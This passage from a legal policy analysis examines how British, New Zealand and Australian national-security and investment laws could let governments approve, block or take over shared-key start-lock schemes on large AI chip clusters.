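| Reserve some chips for an intelligence agency | The Home Secretary and a Judicial Commissioner |
| Forbid the lock | The Home Secretary and a Judicial Commissioner |
| Confirm either order after a review | The Home Secretary and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner |
| Read customers' private data on the chips | Usually a minister and a Judicial Commissioner, through a warrant |

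An order to reserve chips or forbid the lock would have to be a national security notice, so the Home Secretary could not lawfully use it to give a favoured company cheap computing power, or to stop an opposition party or a newspaper from using AI. The laws governing the intelligence agencies also forbid them to further the interests of any political party, so an agency could not run the chips for the government's election campaign.

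A government with such a motive would not admit it. It might tell the Commissioner that a hostile state was close to a dangerous breakthrough and that British agencies needed every chip they could get. Judges tend to defer to ministers on such threats, and the operator would not be there to contradict the claim. The Commissioner could still ask why the agencies needed 20,000 chips when 500 might do, and why other customers had to leave. An order for the whole cluster would be much harder to justify than one for part of it.

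The government could not easily replace an uncooperative Commissioner. The Prime Minister appoints Commissioners, but only on the recommendation of the Lord Chancellor and senior judges, and normally needs a vote in both Houses of Parliament to remove one early. It would be easier to wait for the Commissioner's three-year term to end.

If a Commissioner approved a notice, the operator could ask for a review, but the standstill might then delay Scheme A for up to 180 days. During that time the operator alone would decide what the chips ran, apart from any jobs the notice lawfully required. The government would therefore have only one company to persuade, though the delay would not give it sole use of the cluster.

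All of these checks depend on the operator resisting. If its directors were willing to help, they could cancel Scheme A themselves and rent all 20,000 chips to the government under an ordinary contract. The Home Secretary would not need a notice, so no Judicial Commissioner would have to approve the arrangement.

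## Laws that do let a government forbid a change or transfer in advance

A company that reports a change under section 258A can go ahead after a reasonable time, even if the Home Secretary dislikes it. Other laws make companies wait for permission. The clearest British example is the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, under which buying control of certain companies has no legal effect until the government approves it. A cybersecurity Bill now before Parliament, and telecommunications laws in New Zealand and Australia, fall between these two approaches.

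### Buying a company in a sensitive area

The 2021 Act lets a minister examine deals that might harm national security. The law firm Ashurst's *UK national security and investment control regime* notes that British buyers are not exempt, so the Act can apply to a shared-key scheme whose keyholders are all in the UK.

The duty to notify covers purchases of shares or voting rights in companies that work in listed areas of the economy. The original regulations listed 17 areas, including AI, computing hardware, data infrastructure and cryptographic authentication. A buyer must get approval before its stake passes 25%, 50% or 75%, or before it gains enough votes to pass or block the company's resolutions.

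The minister has 30 working days to clear the purchase or call it in for a full assessment. The assessment takes up to 30 working days, and the minister can add another 45. The process can take 105 working days, or about five months, not counting days during the assessment when the government is waiting for information it has demanded. Any further extension needs the buyer's agreement.

A purchase completed without approval is void, and the UK government (2023) warns that the buyer may also face civil or criminal penalties. At the end of a review, the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a Cabinet Office minister, can clear the deal, impose conditions, block it or unwind it. No judge has to approve the decision, although the companies can challenge it in court afterwards.

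The government has used the power to unwind a deal in the chip industry. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, took over Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in Wales, in July 2021. The duty to notify had not yet begun, but the Act let ministers review earlier deals. In November 2022 the business secretary, who then made these decisions, ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the factory.

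The duty to notify could apply to a shared-key scheme that works through company ownership. Suppose five keyholders set up a company to own the chips and each take 20% of the votes. None holds more than 25%, so none would ordinarily have to notify. If two of them agreed to always vote together, the Act could treat each as holding 40%.

### Whether keyholders gain control of the chips

In Schemes A and B the operator still owns its chips and the keyholders buy no shares, so the duty to notify does not apply. But the minister can also call in deals over assets. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Quick Reference Guide* (2022), these include moveable property and information with commercial value, as well as assets abroad used in connection with activities in the UK. AI chips and model weights fit that description.

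Under section 9 of the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a person can gain control of an asset without buying it. The person need only acquire a right "in, or in relation to" the asset that lets them use it, or direct or control its use, more than before. In July 2022 the government used the Act's power over assets to stop the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, even though the university would have kept the technology.

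A contract that lets keyholders approve large computing jobs seems to give them a right in relation to the chips. Whether they can "direct or control" the chips depends partly on how many of the five keyholders must sign. A single keyholder can veto every large job only if all five must sign, and that veto looks like control.

With a lower threshold, the minister could still argue that the keyholders have control as a group. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that joint acquirers can gain control of an asset. The Act also combines the rights of people who have arranged in advance how they will exercise them together. But the keyholders in Scheme A are meant to judge each job independently. The three-signature rule determines how to count their votes and leaves each free to vote as it likes, so they could reasonably argue that they have made no such arrangement.

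Keyholders could also argue that they only refuse jobs and can't order the operator to run one. This argument is weaker if they approve software updates too, because section 9 defines "use" to include altering or manipulating an asset. Deciding what code a chip will accept gives them more control over it than only approving jobs.

Even if the keyholders did gain control, the minister could forbid the arrangement only to deal with a risk to national security, such as a keyholder that answers to a hostile state. The minister might then order the operator only to replace that keyholder, since any order must be proportionate.

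The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* covers arrangements "in progress or contemplation", so the minister could act before the keyholders signed a contract. The minister can also act after the launch, ordinarily within five years and no more than six months after learning of the deal. An operator that wanted certainty could notify the government voluntarily. If the minister cleared the scheme, the government could call it in later only if it had received false or misleading information.

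Because the 2021 Act asks who controls the chips, it could reach Scheme A, which section 258A probably does not cover.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Britain's main cybersecurity rules are the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which cover services such as energy, water and transport. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is not yet law, would extend them to data centres and give ministers power to issue directions. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). If the Bill passes, the government would still need to make further regulations to bring the power to issue directions into force.

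According to Westminster Brief, a minister told peers that data centres above the Bill's size thresholds would count as essential services. The Bill as introduced set the threshold at one megawatt of computing load, or ten megawatts for a data centre that serves only its owner's business. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each drawing up to 700 watts, needs 14 megawatts for the chips alone, so it would exceed either threshold.

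The Bill's notification duties mostly concern events that have already happened. A data centre would have to give an initial report of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. These duties would not require an operator to announce a planned key scheme.

Clause 43 would give ministers more power. The UK government's factsheet *Power to direct regulated entities*, updated in March 2026, explains that a minister could order a regulated company to take or avoid specified actions if a "security or operational compromise", or the threat of one, put national security at risk. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to £17 million or 10% of its turnover, whichever was higher.

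The factsheet's example is a hostile state hiding in an essential service's network, which has little in common with an operator installing its own lock. The Bill's wording may cover more. The definition of a compromise in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes anything that compromises the "availability, functionality or reliability" of a system. A minister could argue that a lock has this effect if foreign keyholders can use it to refuse large jobs. The operator would answer that the system was working as designed.

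### Orders about suppliers

In August 2026 the government tabled a second power, which fits shared keys better than the first. A minister could give a company a "vendor-related direction" if its use of another person's goods, services or facilities might create a risk to national security. The minister would not need to show that anything had gone wrong with the company's systems. The direction could forbid the company from installing a product, restrict how it used a service, or require it to remove, disable or modify equipment it already had.

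Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, traces the power to the law Britain used to remove Huawei equipment from its 5G networks. Under that law, ministers must publicly designate a supplier as a risk before acting against it. The August amendments would not require this designation, or require that the supplier receive a copy of the order.

No judge would approve the direction in advance. Ministers would normally consult both the company and the supplier, but could skip consultation on national security grounds. They could also forbid the company to disclose the direction. However, they would ordinarily have to publish a notice naming the company that received it, and report the number of directions to Parliament each year. Section 258A gives ministers a lighter power but requires neither of these disclosures.

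A related amendment resembles section 258A more closely. Under it, ministers could set up a mandatory referral scheme requiring specified companies to report certain transactions, so that a minister could decide whether to give a direction. The scheme could cover proposed transactions and select them by value, type or supplier.

Under the amendment, later regulations would set out when a company must report. Other regulations could set a deadline for the minister's decision and allow that deadline to be extended or paused. Whether the company would have to wait for the decision would probably depend on those regulations. The government also plans a voluntary version, in which a company unsure about a supplier could ask for a risk assessment, according to IT Pro's *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* (2026).

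Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding proposed more drastic regulations that would let a minister shut down data centres or widely used AI systems in an emergency that threatened catastrophe. Operators would have to install any equipment needed to comply, and refusing could bring two years in prison. This power could exist alongside Scheme A, because the keyholders decide whether a large job starts, while the minister would decide whether the data centre keeps running. But the keyholders would no longer be the only outsiders able to stop the chips from working.

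The proposal probably did not succeed against ministers' wishes. Peers defeated the government twice on the Bill in October, but those votes concerned regular reviews of the law and a register of hostile foreign powers, according to *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026).

The government added a clause of its own on AI that month. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower purpose, which is to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. In both accounts the clause is aimed at the safety of AI models, so an order about suppliers would be a more natural way to attack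 a start lock.

### New Zealand's duty to notify

New Zealand has a notification duty similar to section 258A, but its law can stop a company from proceeding. Under the Telecommunications (Interception Capability and Security) Act 2013, network operators must tell the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), the country's signals intelligence agency, about certain plans. The duty applies to all network operators unless the agency exempts them, so the government does not need to give each company a secret notice.

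The duty covers sensitive parts of a network, including control centres, interception equipment and places where large amounts of customer data collect. An operator must report plans to buy equipment for these areas, to change their architecture, or to make a change that may affect their "ownership, control, oversight, or supervision". It must report a purchase before approaching suppliers, and other changes while it is still developing the proposal. Section 258A does not tie notification to a particular stage of planning.

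If the GCSB finds more than a minimal security risk, the operator must not carry out the plan and must propose a way to reduce the risk. If the proposal would still leave a significant risk, the GCSB can refer the matter to a minister, who can forbid the plan.

In a case that became public in November 2018, Spark, one of the country's main phone companies, told the GCSB that it wanted to use Huawei equipment in its 5G network. The agency replied that the plan would raise significant national security risks. Spark said that the law therefore prevented it from going ahead, so the plan stopped without an order from a minister. Spark built the network with other suppliers.

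### Australia's duty to notify

Australia added a notification duty to its Telecommunications Act 1997 in 2018 and moved it to the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 in 2025. Telecommunications companies must tell the Department of Home Affairs about any planned change that is likely to have a material adverse effect on their ability to protect their networks. Outsourcing the management of a network or moving important equipment abroad might qualify.

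Officials have 30 days to respond. They can warn the company of a risk and suggest ways to reduce it, but the company does not need their consent to make the change. To forbid the change, a minister must give a direction, which requires an adverse security assessment from ASIO, Australia's domestic intelligence agency. This is close to the British arrangement, except that an Australian company knows how long officials have to reply.

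Australia's best-known exclusion of suppliers happened outside this process. In August 2018, weeks before the duty took effect, the government issued 5G security guidance that in practice kept the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE out of the new networks.

### The laws compared

| Law | Who notifies | What they report | Must they wait? | Who can forbid it | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
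| Section 258A of the 2016 Act | An operator with a notification notice | Changes with a material effect on its ability to assist | For a reasonable time, but not for an answer | Nobody under this section; other notices need the Home Secretary and a Judicial Commissioner | None public |
| Australia's critical infrastructure law | Telecommunications companies | Changes likely to harm their ability to protect networks | Not for consent; officials have 30 days to respond | A minister, after an ASIO assessment | Huawei's exclusion from 5G came through earlier guidance |
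| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, supplier orders as tabled in August 2026 | Nobody, unless ministers create a referral scheme | Transactions that the scheme specifies | Depends on later regulations | A minister | Not yet law |
| 2021 Act, assets | Nobody has to; the parties may choose to | Control of property or information | Only if the minister orders it | A Cabinet Office minister | The government blocked the University of Manchester's licence |
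| New Zealand's 2013 Act | Network operators | Purchases and changes in sensitive parts of a network | Yes, if the GCSB finds more than a minimal risk | The GCSB can hold up a plan; a minister can ban it | Spark gave up Huawei equipment for 5G |
| 2021 Act, company purchases | The buyer | Control of a company in a listed area | Yes, until the government approves | A Cabinet Office minister | Nexperia had to sell most of Newport Wafer Fab |

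Schemes A and B would face much the same risk under the two British laws outside the 2016 Act. In both schemes, the operator gives outsiders a say over its chips and relies on their signing service, which a minister could treat as a service from another supplier. In Scheme B, the keyholders also control access to a second asset, the model weights. A minister worried about foreign influence could object to either scheme even without wanting to read a customer's prompts.

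Scheme C would be more exposed to the new Bill than it is to section 258A. It would not matter that the data centre has no record of assistance. If the data centre is large enough to be regulated, a minister could forbid it to install the locked chips, or order it to disable the lock if its engineers could do so. This would work even though the designer is abroad, because the order would go to the data centre. The order would not make the designer remove the lock from chips it sells to anyone else.

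The 2021 Act might also apply to Scheme C, because a single keyholder body can block every large job and so can more easily be said to control the chips than any one of five keyholders. But section 9 requires the body to have acquired a right or interest. If the designer built in the lock and the data centre never agreed to it, the body might have power over the chips without any legal right to them.

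The foreign duties would matter only if an operator ran a similar scheme in those countries, and mainly if it was a telecommunications company. A New Zealand phone company that put a large store of customer data under five keyholders would be changing its "control" or "oversight", and would have to report the plan even if it could still read every file. A specialist AI cloud company might not be a network operator. In Australia, the telecommunications duty probably wouldn't apply to such a company either. But the same Act covers some data storage and processing businesses, and a minister can give directions to those businesses without first receiving a report.
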